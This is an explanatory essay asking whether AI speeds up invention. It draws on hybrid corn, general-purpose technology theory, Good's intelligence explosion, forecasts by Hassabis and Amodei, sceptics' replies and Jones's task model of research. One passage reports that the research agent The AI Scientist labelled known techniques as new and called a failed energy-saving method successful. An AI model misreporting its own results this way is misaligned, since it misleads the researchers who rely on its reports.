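# Is AI a meta-technology? The claim that AI speeds up the development of other technologies

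## What the claim says and where it came from

A *meta-technology* is a technology that improves the process of inventing or developing other technologies. People who call artificial intelligence (AI) a meta-technology mean that it speeds up this process. Suppose a computer program sorts through a million possible compounds and picks the fifty that a chemist should try first in a new battery. If its choices are good, the battery arrives years earlier, and so do the products that depend on it. By contrast, an electric lamp that lets a workshop stay open after dark only helps it make more of the things it already knows how to make.

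"Meta-technology" is a loose term used in public discussion. Economists mostly use two narrower terms, which can both apply to the same technology. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. An *invention of a method of invention*, such as the microscope, is a new tool or procedure that makes research more productive.

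Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why the distinction matters for growth. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while workplaces were adopting it. Once they all had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The electric dynamo did more. It first replaced the belts that carried power from a steam engine to each machine, and then it let factory owners rearrange the whole floor, which brought further gains. The microscope lowered the cost of research, and Baily and colleagues expect inventions of that type to raise productivity growth for a sustained period. (They find traits of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images.)

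To reason about research in this way, economists write down an *idea production function*, an equation that links what goes into research (people, machines, existing knowledge) to the rate of progress that comes out. The simplest version is:

rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher

Microscopes and better libraries raise progress per researcher, but it can fall as the easy discoveries run out. If discoveries get harder fast enough, a single improvement in method speeds up progress for a while and then wears off, as the light bulb's effect did. The "sustained" gains that Baily and colleagues describe would then require methods that keep improving.

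Economists usually measure the result by *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If a country's output grows by 3 per cent in a year, and extra workers and machines account for 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by the remaining 1 per cent. Economists often treat it as a measure of technological progress, although it also includes the effects of anything else that changes output without changing the measured inputs.

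### Inventing a way to invent

The idea is much older than AI. In "The Nineteenth Century", a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention". He estimated that writing had taken about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred. In the nineteenth century, people came to expect the next advance and organised themselves to achieve it. German technical schools and universities trained professionals to solve one problem after another, so progress no longer depended on an occasional genius. Whitehead also thought it a great mistake to treat a scientific idea as a finished invention, because turning one into the other takes a period of intense design work.

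On this account, one of the most powerful meta-technologies so far was a way of training and organising people. So AI would not be the first technology to speed up the development of others, and anyone who claims it is new in this respect has to point to how much, or in what way, it speeds them up.

Economists' standard example comes from farming. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) sought to explain why farmers in some American states planted hybrid seed much earlier than farmers in others. The explanation depended on what kind of invention hybrid corn was.

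Plant breeders had known since at least Darwin's day that a cross between unlike plants can be more vigorous than either parent. In 1908 G. H. Shull suggested a controlled way to exploit this. The breeder fertilises a corn plant with its own pollen, does the same with its descendants for four or more years, and discards the poor lines. The surviving inbred lines are feeble and yield less than ordinary corn. But when the breeder crosses two unrelated inbred lines, the vigour returns, and some of the crosses are markedly better than the original varieties.

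For ten years this was of little practical use. The crossed seed had to grow on one of the feeble inbred parents, so it was scarce and expensive, and the kernels were often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, suggested the double cross. The breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the two offspring. The seed sold to farmers then grows on a vigorous hybrid plant, so a seed company can produce it in quantity.

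At this point the breeders had a procedure for developing hybrids, but somebody had to repeat the breeding for each area before farmers there had a suitable hybrid to plant. Growing seasons, insects and diseases differ from place to place, so a hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Alabama. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing".

Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly where breeders had adapted it to local conditions. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 per cent more than older varieties, and that their share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Seed companies went first to the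 areas where they expected the largest profits, and the Southeast's public experiment stations produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) reports that farmers in West Africa got hybrid corn seventy years after farmers in Iowa, and that farmers in Central Africa still had none when it was written.

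Griliches distinguished this delay, which he called the availability problem, from the acceptance problem of how fast farmers adopted a good hybrid once they could buy one. He fitted an S-shaped curve to each area's adoption figures, with a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. Almost no farmers planted their whole crop with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Adoption was faster where the gain in bushels per acre was larger. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, it levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent of the acreage because the better seed was not profitable on poor land. So a better method of inventing makes inventions available sooner, but how fast people adopt them then depends on profit and habit.

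Evenson and Kislev also offer a way to calculate what a better method is worth. They treat breeding as a search: every trial is a random draw from the varieties that the existing plants and techniques could yield, and the breeder keeps the best one. If *n* is the number of trials, the expected value of the best variety is approximately

E(*n*) = α + β ln *n*

where α and β describe the pool of possible varieties. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the number of trials adds the same amount, about 0.69β. Going from 10 trials to 20 gains as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, for a thousandth of the extra work. (Where outstanding candidates are less rare than the model assumes, additional trials pay better than this.)

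The breeder's other option is to improve the pool, which Evenson and Kislev call recharge. New genetic material, or a technique for crossing related species, raises the value of every later trial. A few international research centres did much of this work in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through developing countries from the 1960s. The centres employed less than 5 per cent of the agricultural scientists involved, but 36 per cent of the new varieties of ten major food crops came from crosses the centres had made, and another 20 per cent had a parent from one of them.

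The same arithmetic applies to the battery program described at the start. If it screens more compounds of a familiar kind, it moves along the logarithmic curve and its gains shrink relative to the effort, but if it leads chemists to a better class of compounds, it raises the whole curve. Either program would count as a meta-technology, though one could be worth far more than the other.

### The last invention

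In all of this, breeders did the inventing, using a better procedure. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good considered a machine that would do the inventing too. Good was a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and was a friend of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, according to CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*.

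Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who repeat the phrase often leave out that condition.

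Much of the argument depends on how Good defines an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that beats people at every intellectual task must also beat them at design. The definition leaves open how large each improvement would be, how long it would take, and whether anyone can build the first machine. Good offered a guess about the last question in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for twice the money, but he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

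Good also wrote that until someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working closely together would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the person supplying imagination. But he thought a large part of imagination could become routine for a machine, just as many chess ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master.

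The term general-purpose technology entered economics separately. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995), which they circulated in 1992, examines why a few technologies seem to drive growth across whole economies. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, semiconductors and the internet among the examples, and attributes the sustained growth to complementarity. Better semiconductors make it worthwhile to invent new devices that use them, and the new devices make it worthwhile to improve semiconductors again. Corn breeding never had that reach, because the double cross was no use in fields such as engine design. Semiconductors gave engineers in many industries a new component, but the engineers still had to work out what to build with it.

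### What people now say about AI

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs it as part of Google, told early investors that the business plan had two steps. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled them as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. "Everything else" meant the big questions of science and medicine, though he now takes it more broadly. He said there were too many such questions for one lifetime, so it made sense to build a tool that would let the best scientists work much faster. He also called AI a general-purpose technology, and "maybe *the* general purpose technology".

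Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has taken up Good's phrase. Shah, in *Nick Bostrom*, quotes him as calling AI the last invention we will need to make, because a superintelligent system "will do the inventing far better than we can". In another extract that Shah published, Bostrom says that this is true by definition, and that such a system could quickly develop molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology and weapons of all kinds. A superintelligence would be the better inventor by definition, but it doesn't follow that it would develop these technologies quickly. Corn breeders, for example, needed four or more years of inbreeding because the plants had to grow, and a cleverer breeder would have chosen better lines but still had to wait for each growing season.

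Hassabis and Bostrom make different claims, although people often quote them in support of the same one. Hassabis says he plans for AI to be a superb tool for science, while Bostrom claims that AI will be the inventor. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is closer to Bostrom, since he describes a future AI that does all of a biologist's job, not just the data analysis.

In the idea production function, a tool raises progress per researcher but leaves the number of researchers unchanged. An AI that can do a researcher's entire job adds to the number of researchers, which can then grow as fast as people can build computers to run it. *Could AI accelerate economic growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that training a powerful AI takes far more computer chips than running it, so whoever has trained one could have enough chips to run it on billions of tasks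 at once. It describes hypothetical research organisations in which AIs manage other AIs across millions of projects, day and night.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, Hassabis says that for the next decade or so scientists should think of AI as a tool. He expects human experts to supply the conjectures and hypotheses, and AI to make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, he says, AI systems may become more like collaborators. Even a tenfold gain would be an extraordinary change if it applied to all of a scientist's work, but Hassabis does not break the figures down by task.

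He also says that present techniques suit a problem only if it meets three conditions. Researchers must be able to describe it as a search through an enormous space of possibilities, they need a clear objective to maximise or minimise, and they need either enough data to learn the shape of that space or a simulator that can generate the data. Protein structure met all three. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, then used it to predict the structures of some 200 million proteins. This is strong evidence for AI as a tool but weak evidence for AI as the inventor, because people chose the problem, collected the data and defined success.

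Hassabis thought AI lacked the ability to ask the right question, which he calls the hardest part of science. He proposes testing for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His answer for the systems of the time was "clearly no". He said this before AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, but people had already posed those problems, and his test is about posing them.

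## Stating the claim so that evidence can refute it

"AI speeds up the development of other technologies" could mean that a chemist finishes a search a week early, or that a hundred years of discoveries arrive in ten. Evidence for the first would do almost nothing to support the second. The sentence covers at least four claims, which run from weak to strong:

1. The *useful-tool claim*: AI makes research more productive in some fields.
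2. The *general-tool claim*: AI makes research more productive in most fields.
3. The *acceleration claim*: AI raises the rate of progress across many technologies, and by more than earlier research tools did.
4. The *inventor claim*: AI carries out invention itself, including the invention of better AI.

To refute the useful-tool claim, a critic would have to show that researchers with AI get no more out of their time and money than similar researchers without it, in every field that has tried it. One clear success is enough to establish the claim, and AlphaFold's protein structures are a clear success. Even writers who object to grander descriptions of AI accept this much. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes*, cite a study of the health sciences by Bianchini and colleagues, who found that deep learning was an auxiliary tool alongside existing research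 practices. (Deep learning trains a large neural network, a program that adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match the examples it receives. Most current AI uses it.)

The general-tool claim needs evidence that most fields benefit from AI as well as use it, because a laboratory could write all its grant applications with AI and still discover nothing extra. The claim would be false if researchers everywhere had tried AI for several years and only a few fields had gained, such as those that meet Hassabis's three conditions. Its main defenders here are economists. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argued in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018) that deep learning could become a general method of invention, and Baily and colleagues make a similar case for generative AI.

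Testing whether AI speeds up the development of other technologies requires an estimate of how fast they would have developed without it. Suppose that battery capacity improves by 3 per cent a year, and that without new research tools the rate would drop to 2 per cent because the easy improvements have run out. If AI keeps the rate at 3 per cent, batteries improve 50 per cent faster than they would have without it, but a graph of battery capacity shows no change in the trend. Baily and colleagues raise the same problem for productivity. They expect generative AI to raise growth above what it would otherwise be, but if the effect of earlier machine learning is fading, generative AI may have to match that effect just to keep growth where it was. The historical trend also includes the contributions of earlier tools such as microscopes and computers, so a technology that only maintains the trend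 has at best equalled them.

So the acceleration claim fails if researchers in most fields adopt AI and progress in those fields stays close to its old trend. How long it takes to test the claim depends on what was predicted. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that many people in AI and AI safety expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and think it will soon afterwards compress perhaps a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams points out that such claims combine a direction with a speed and a scale. A century in a decade is ten times the usual rate, so ten years of progress at the usual rate after superintelligence arrives would refute the prediction. No observation could refute the claim that "AI will eventually speed everything up", because it doesn't specify when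 or by how much.

The inventor claim has two parts, and one can be true without the other. The first is that AI can do the whole job of inventing. The entrepreneur Richard Socher made this claim in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), where he envisioned a machine that invents future inventions. Good and Bostrom say the same of machines that surpass people at every intellectual task. The first part is false of any AI system that still needs people to choose the problem, plan the work or recognise the result.

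The second part of the claim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that researchers at GovAI and the University of Oxford have proposed 14 measures of how far AI companies have succeeded in automating their own research and overseeing the automation. The newsletter treats automated AI research as a necessary condition for recursive self-improvement. This part of the claim fails if companies can't hand that research over to AI, and it may fail even if they can, because each generation of AI might speed up the next by less than the one before. Newport (2026) rejects the whole idea in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that the AI companies avoid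 this problem by claiming that their models will work it out.

The inventor claim is the boldest of the four, but it doesn't guarantee that other technologies will develop faster. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes a scenario in which automated research makes AI improve dramatically faster while most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice. In that scenario, corn would still take a season to grow. Finding out whether drugs, batteries or crops are improving faster requires measuring each of them directly.

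### Counting papers and patents

Cockburn and colleagues asked which kinds of AI might be general-purpose research tools. A research tool can be powerful without being general. Genetically engineered laboratory mice, for example, changed biomedical research but have no obvious use in aerospace. An invention can also be both a product and a research tool. Lenses were used in spectacles, and later in microscopes and telescopes, which opened up new areas of science.

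Cockburn and colleagues divided AI into three branches. In symbolic systems, programmers write down rules of reasoning for the computer to follow. Robotics builds machines that sense and act on their surroundings. Learning systems, such as neural networks, work out patterns from data. Work on symbolic systems seemed to them to have stalled. They classified examples of the other branches, along with one older research tool, by asking whether each was a general-purpose technology and whether it was an invention of a method of invention:

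| | Narrow use | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| A method of invention | Fixed algorithms for one kind of research, such as functional MRI | Deep learning |

An industrial robot on a car assembly line makes products, and nobody uses it to invent anything. Self-driving cars might change many industries, but they would do so as a product. The algorithms behind functional MRI, which turn brain scans into a record of brain activity, created a new way of doing brain research but have little use outside it.

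Cockburn and colleagues put deep learning in the last cell because it makes predictions, and researchers in many fields spend much of their effort finding out which candidate will work. In Evenson and Kislev's model of research as a search, the breeder pays for every trial, whereas a trained network can score one more candidate at very little cost. When Cockburn and colleagues wrote, the start-up Atomwise was already using networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active, but no drug found by such methods had reached the market.

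To test the argument, they searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for AI keywords. They could assign 95,840 publications from 1955 to 2015 to a branch of AI or to AI in general. About 61 per cent concerned learning, 22 per cent robotics and 12 per cent symbolic systems. They also collected 13,615 American patents from 1990 to 2014, identified by the patent office's categories and by keywords in the titles. Then they separated the computer science publications from those in other fields. If deep learning was becoming a general research method, papers about learning should have been spreading into the fields that could use it.

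After 2009, the number of learning papers outside computer science more than doubled in seven years, and these papers came to make up just under half of all AI publications. Robotics papers outside computer science also increased, but less steeply and for a shorter time. Cockburn and colleagues scaled up nine months of data for 2015 to estimate that nearly two thirds of all AI publications were outside computer science by the end of that year. In medicine, radiology and economics, learning papers increased relative to papers in the other branches of AI, but in mathematics their number fell slightly. The patents showed no comparable shift. Robotics still had the most patents at the end of 2014, although learning patents had begun to increase faster.

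These counts are good evidence that researchers in many fields had taken up learning systems, but much weaker evidence that the systems made research more productive, because a fashionable method also produces a lot of papers. Cockburn and colleagues mention that interest in learning research had gone in and out of fashion in the United States. A radiology paper about software that finds tumours in patients' scans would also count towards the total, though such software automates a doctor's ordinary work and invents nothing. Cockburn and colleagues concluded only that learning had some of the hallmarks of a general-purpose technology. Their claim that it was also a method of invention remained a hypothesis, supported by argument and examples.

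### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily and colleagues ask the same question about generative AI. A made-up example shows why it matters whether AI resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. Suppose electric lighting raises output per hour by 5 per cent and workplaces take ten years to install it. Output per hour then grows about half a percentage point faster each year for ten years, after which it returns to its old growth rate.

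The dynamo produced a series of overlapping gains of this kind, because each new use started its own round of adoption. The core invention in a general-purpose technology also keeps improving, which raises the output that adopters are moving towards and brings in users who couldn't afford it before. Growth can stay high as long as new rounds keep starting, though factories took decades to reorganise around the dynamo.

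The microscope affected the rate of discovery. If a better instrument lets a laboratory make six discoveries a year instead of five, the laboratory gains an extra discovery every year, unless discoveries become harder quickly enough to cancel the gain. Each extra discovery can start its own round of adoption.

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with the dynamo on the three marks of a general-purpose technology, and they find the clearest evidence for continual improvement. They exclude improvement that developers get simply by spending more on larger models, because productivity rises only when the same inputs achieve more. Progress was still fast by that standard. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Computation also became cheaper. Graphics-chip capacity of a trillion operations a second cost about $1,160 at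 the going rate in 2007 and about $20 in 2024. As evidence of further inventions, they cite coding assistants, better control of robots and new ways of organising product design. Wide adoption was the weakest part of the case in 2025, when few firms other than large corporations had taken up the technology.

Their case for comparing generative AI with the microscope is less unified. They sort earlier methods of invention into four groups and look for a use of generative AI in each: tools for observing, such as the telescope; tools for analysing, such as the mainframe computer; tools for communicating, such as the printing press; and ways of organising research, such as General Electric's corporate laboratory, set up in 1900. Generative AI can fill in the damaged parts of a telescope image. It can analyse attitudes in large collections of text, which lets social scientists ask questions they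 couldn't study before, and it can draft literature reviews and grant applications. Researchers can also use it to build a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient or a machine, and run some of their tests on the model with less institutional support.

Baily and colleagues' classification supports the claim that generative AI is a general research tool by showing what the technology can do, but it leaves open whether, and by how much, AI speeds up research. They acknowledge that drafting with AI may save no time once someone has checked and corrected the draft. Early versions of their paper cited a 2024 study by Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI had substantially sped up the discovery of materials. Baily and colleagues stopped relying on the study after Toner-Rodgers's own institution and prominent researchers questioned whether it was genuine, and they noted that credible evidence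 on the efficiency of research would be timely.

### One tool among many

Several earlier inventions also sped up invention. Writing preserved discoveries, and printing spread them. Microscopes showed biologists things that nobody had seen, computers did calculations that no team of people could finish, and research laboratories put specialists to work on the same problem. A sceptic can therefore grant that AI is a meta-technology and still ask why anyone should expect more from it than from these.

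This objection applies to the acceleration claim, that AI does more than earlier research tools, and to the inventor claim, that AI does something they never did. It is consistent with the useful-tool and general-tool claims, and in fact depends on AI being a useful research tool. Several writers have developed versions of the objection. For each version, it helps to ask whether the two sides expect to observe different things, because if they don't, they disagree only about words.

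The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the label doesn't rule out AI transforming society. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that a technology brings its benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so better design can't remove them. They call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological.

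Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about the world that do conflict with the acceleration claim. They say that AI usually speeds up the parts of a job that earlier technologies had already made efficient, while regulation and other external constraints slow the rest. In scientific research, they say, competition is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race and don't ultimately benefit society. This could happen if, for instance, every applicant for a research post used AI to publish twice as many papers. A sustained rise in useful results across many fields would show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

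Much of the rest of their case concerns adoption. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm done by the delay. An AI might design a better control system within a month, and the authorities might still take twenty years to install it. This is Griliches's distinction between availability and acceptance. So a person who says that AI speeds up invention can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on society will arrive slowly. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who treat a future general AI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve the impurities of human institutions. Their objection is also to a forecast about institutions, and it doesn't settle how fast invention will go.

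The disagreement over the inventor claim is partly about facts and partly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the AI community was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and that even if it happened it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles outside the AI would remain. In a footnote they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, notes that they exclude "superintelligent" AI from their account of how people and machines will divide the work, because they think the usual concept of it is incoherent. Anyone who thinks the concept makes sense will find that this part of their account leaves out the most important case.

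Newport denies that the AI companies can build superintelligent systems, so he would be wrong if they built one. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Evidence against their view has to come from what happens after a breakthrough.

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, argued in Project Syndicate in 2024 that AI is part of the information and communications revolution, which began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. In her account, the internet brought a second leap in the 1990s, and AI may be the third. She distinguishes a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution, which is a cluster of related technologies, usually with a cheap, widely used input and a new infrastructure. She places AI in the existing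 cluster because it depends on the internet and powerful chips. She compares it to plastics, which spread through every industry in the middle of the age of mass production, and to electrification, which depended on cheap steel.

Most of this concerns where to draw the lines between historical periods. Perez and a believer in the acceleration claim could agree on every measurement of progress for the next thirty years and still disagree about whether to call it the late information revolution or the AI revolution. She allows that AI could help make possible breakthroughs in biotechnology and nanotechnology that might lead to a sixth revolution. Her choice of plastics as a parallel does matter, though, because plastics were a general-purpose material that changed what manufacturers could make, but they would belong with the technologies that are not methods of invention in Cockburn and colleagues'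 table. We can therefore infer little from plastics about a technology whose supporters value it mainly as a research tool, and the computer would be a fairer comparison.

Perez makes one factual claim that conflicts with the inventor claim. She says that no single technology, however powerful, can drive a long upsurge of development, because that takes a cluster of technologies. That was true of steam and steel, which people had to combine with other inventions. An AI that could produce the other inventions could in principle supply the cluster itself. Her historical cases can't show whether this is possible, because none of those technologies invented anything.

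Vannuccini and Prytkova question whether economists should class AI as a general-purpose technology, because they find that it fits the standard criteria poorly. Such a technology should be widely used throughout the economy, but they argue that AI had many applications and few users. In a US Census Bureau survey covering more than 4.6 million firms, only 2.8 per cent were using or testing machine learning in 2017. In 2019, job advertisements that mentioned AI made up 2.4 per cent of the total in the information sector and a smaller share in every other sector. They also argue that a general-purpose technology has no close substitute, whereas most industries could have gone back to their older software without collapsing.

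The adoption figures were a fair objection in 2021 but are now out of date. Baily and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the date. Vannuccini and Prytkova say that AI consists of algorithms, chips and data that have to improve together, under pressure from customers with different needs. Makers of self-driving cars need chips that use little power, while drug companies need algorithms whose results can be explained, as well as access to medical records. Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore prefer to call AI a "large technical system", a term for technologies that work as infrastructure, such as telecommunications. The choice of term is a question of words, but it may affect which policies a government considers.

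On research, Vannuccini and Prytkova are closer to the supporters of AI than their title suggests. They say that a general-purpose technology makes innovation more rewarding for the industries that use it, while AI takes part in the search for new combinations of knowledge. They call AI technologies "invention machines" and think they are closer to Griliches's invention of a method of inventing. Their paper is therefore fair to cite against the term "general-purpose technology", but citing it against the idea of AI as a meta-technology is a misreading. They do deny that AI had taken over discovery by 2021, citing the study of the health sciences.

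### Whether AI takes over most of the work

People who expect more from AI than from earlier tools such as the microscope reply that those tools helped inventors with a few of their tasks, while AI may take over most of them. According to Williams, many expect this to happen in AI research itself within a few years.

Baily and colleagues list the stages of a research project, which we can use to examine this reply. Researchers review earlier work, settle on a problem, design the study, find the money for it, collect and analyse the data, and report the results. A microscope helps with collecting data. A printing press helps researchers read earlier work and publish their own. Computers are most useful for analysis, though they came to help with almost every other stage. A generative AI system can contribute to the reading, design, analysis and writing. A research agent is a system that carries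 out a series of steps without a person directing each one, and it is supposed to connect these stages.

A good way to test the reply is to give an AI system the whole research job and check whether its results are new, correct and useful. Beel, Kan and Baumgart did this with The AI Scientist, an agent that the company Sakana presented in 2024. It proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, for as little as $15 each. Baily and colleagues report that, in the evaluation, coding errors stopped five of the system's twelve experiments and it labelled well-known techniques as new. In one experiment meant to save energy, it reported a method as successful even though the method used more computation than before. The system is a poor guide to what AI can do now, since AI has since settled open problems in mathematics.

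Even an agent that passed this test would leave some work to people, such as choosing which projects belong together, recruiting collaborators, training students, and turning results into products. Some of the most valuable work is also hard to assign to any stage. Cockburn and colleagues imagine a deep learning system that has trained on a large collection of X-ray images and quickly finds the double helix structure of DNA. They think a person with a broad knowledge of biology would probably still be needed to notice that the structure suggests how living things pass on their traits. Such a system would be an excellent research tool, but the inventor claim requires one that can also work out why the structure is important.

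Machines have also taken over whole tasks before. Baily and colleagues mention that a century ago most "computers" were people who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers replaced them, and scientists went on to do other work. If AI takes over most tasks but not all, it may follow the same pattern on a larger scale, and the remaining tasks will limit how fast a project can go. How much they slow it depends on how long they take and whether researchers can find ways around them.

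## Calculating how much AI can speed up a research field

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses the *marginal returns to intelligence* to judge how much the tasks that AI can't do will slow research down. These returns are the extra progress that comes from adding more or better thinking while everything else stays the same. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes.

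Amodei's essay assumes that what he calls powerful AI has been built. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition: a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. Many copies would run at once, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it is implausible that such AI could transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time, and equally implausible that it would add very little.

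His most detailed forecast is for biology, where he expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He has worked as a biologist and knows the obstacles. Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years. The data are noisy, and the chemistry of a living body is so complex that it is hard to isolate what any one part does. But he thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, about one a year, and many of these are new ways to measure or intervene in living things. He expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

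Amodei gives three reasons for this. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Finally, many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could work on them at the same time.

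These reasons are suggestive, but they aren't enough to justify a figure of ten. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets a better laboratory and more money, which helps with the next. CRISPR also looks like an obvious opportunity in hindsight because we can ignore all the bacterial mechanisms that nobody has found a use for.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter objects that his forecast may be too low. The commenter says Amodei seems to assume, without arguing for it, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for those 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine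 because factors other than intelligence will limit progress. Both his forecast and the argument in his footnote depend on how strong those limits are, and the essay offers no way to calculate that.

### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that does. Jones is an economist at Northwestern University, and he treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, designing a molecule, testing it on cells and writing up the results. People can do all of the tasks, and machines can do some of them. The speed of research then depends on three numbers:

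- γ (gamma) is the share of the tasks that AI can do.
- *C* is AI's average cost advantage at those tasks. If a dollar spent on AI gets 100 times as much of a task done as a dollar spent on people, *C* is 100. It rises when AI gets better and also when AI gets cheaper.
- θ (theta) measures the strength of the bottlenecks. It is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

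Theta controls how the amounts of work done on different tasks combine into progress. Suppose a laboratory does 100 units of work on half of its tasks and 1 unit on the other half. The ordinary average is 50.5, which would be the right measure if tasks could freely replace one another. With θ = −1, progress follows the harmonic mean, which is only about 2. As θ goes towards minus infinity, progress follows the smallest amount, which is 1. This last case is a strict bottleneck, like a rocket that has every part except the engine. (Economists often express the same idea as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − θ). It is 0.5 when θ is −1 and zero for strict bottlenecks.)

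Jones's machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. To make the calculation easier to follow, we leave out the first two and compare a laboratory where people do everything with one that has the same budget but where AI does a share γ of the tasks.

Suppose the all-human laboratory has a budget of 1, which buys one unit of every task, and call its rate of progress 1. In the other laboratory, AI does half the tasks at a hundredth of the cost, and θ is −1. This laboratory progresses fastest if it does ten times as much of each AI task as of each human task (ten is the square root of the cost advantage), for instance by simulating ten molecules for each one it tests. If it does *x* units of each human task, it spends 0.5*x* on people and 0.5 × 10*x* × 0.01 = 0.05*x* on AI. The total must be 1, so *x* is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The laboratory therefore does 1.8 units of each human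 task and 18 units of each AI task. The harmonic mean of these amounts is 3.3, so research goes 3.3 times as fast.

For other values of θ, the laboratory should do C^(1/(1−θ)) times as much of each AI task as of each human task. Let *B* stand for γC^(θ/(1−θ)) + (1−γ). The budget then pays for 1/*B* units of each human task, and combining all the tasks multiplies this by B^(1/θ). The result is:

speed-up = [γC^(θ/(1−θ)) + (1−γ)]^((1−θ)/θ)

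When θ is −1, this simplifies to 1/[γ/√C + (1−γ)]². With strict bottlenecks it becomes 1/[γ/C + (1−γ)]. Some results are:

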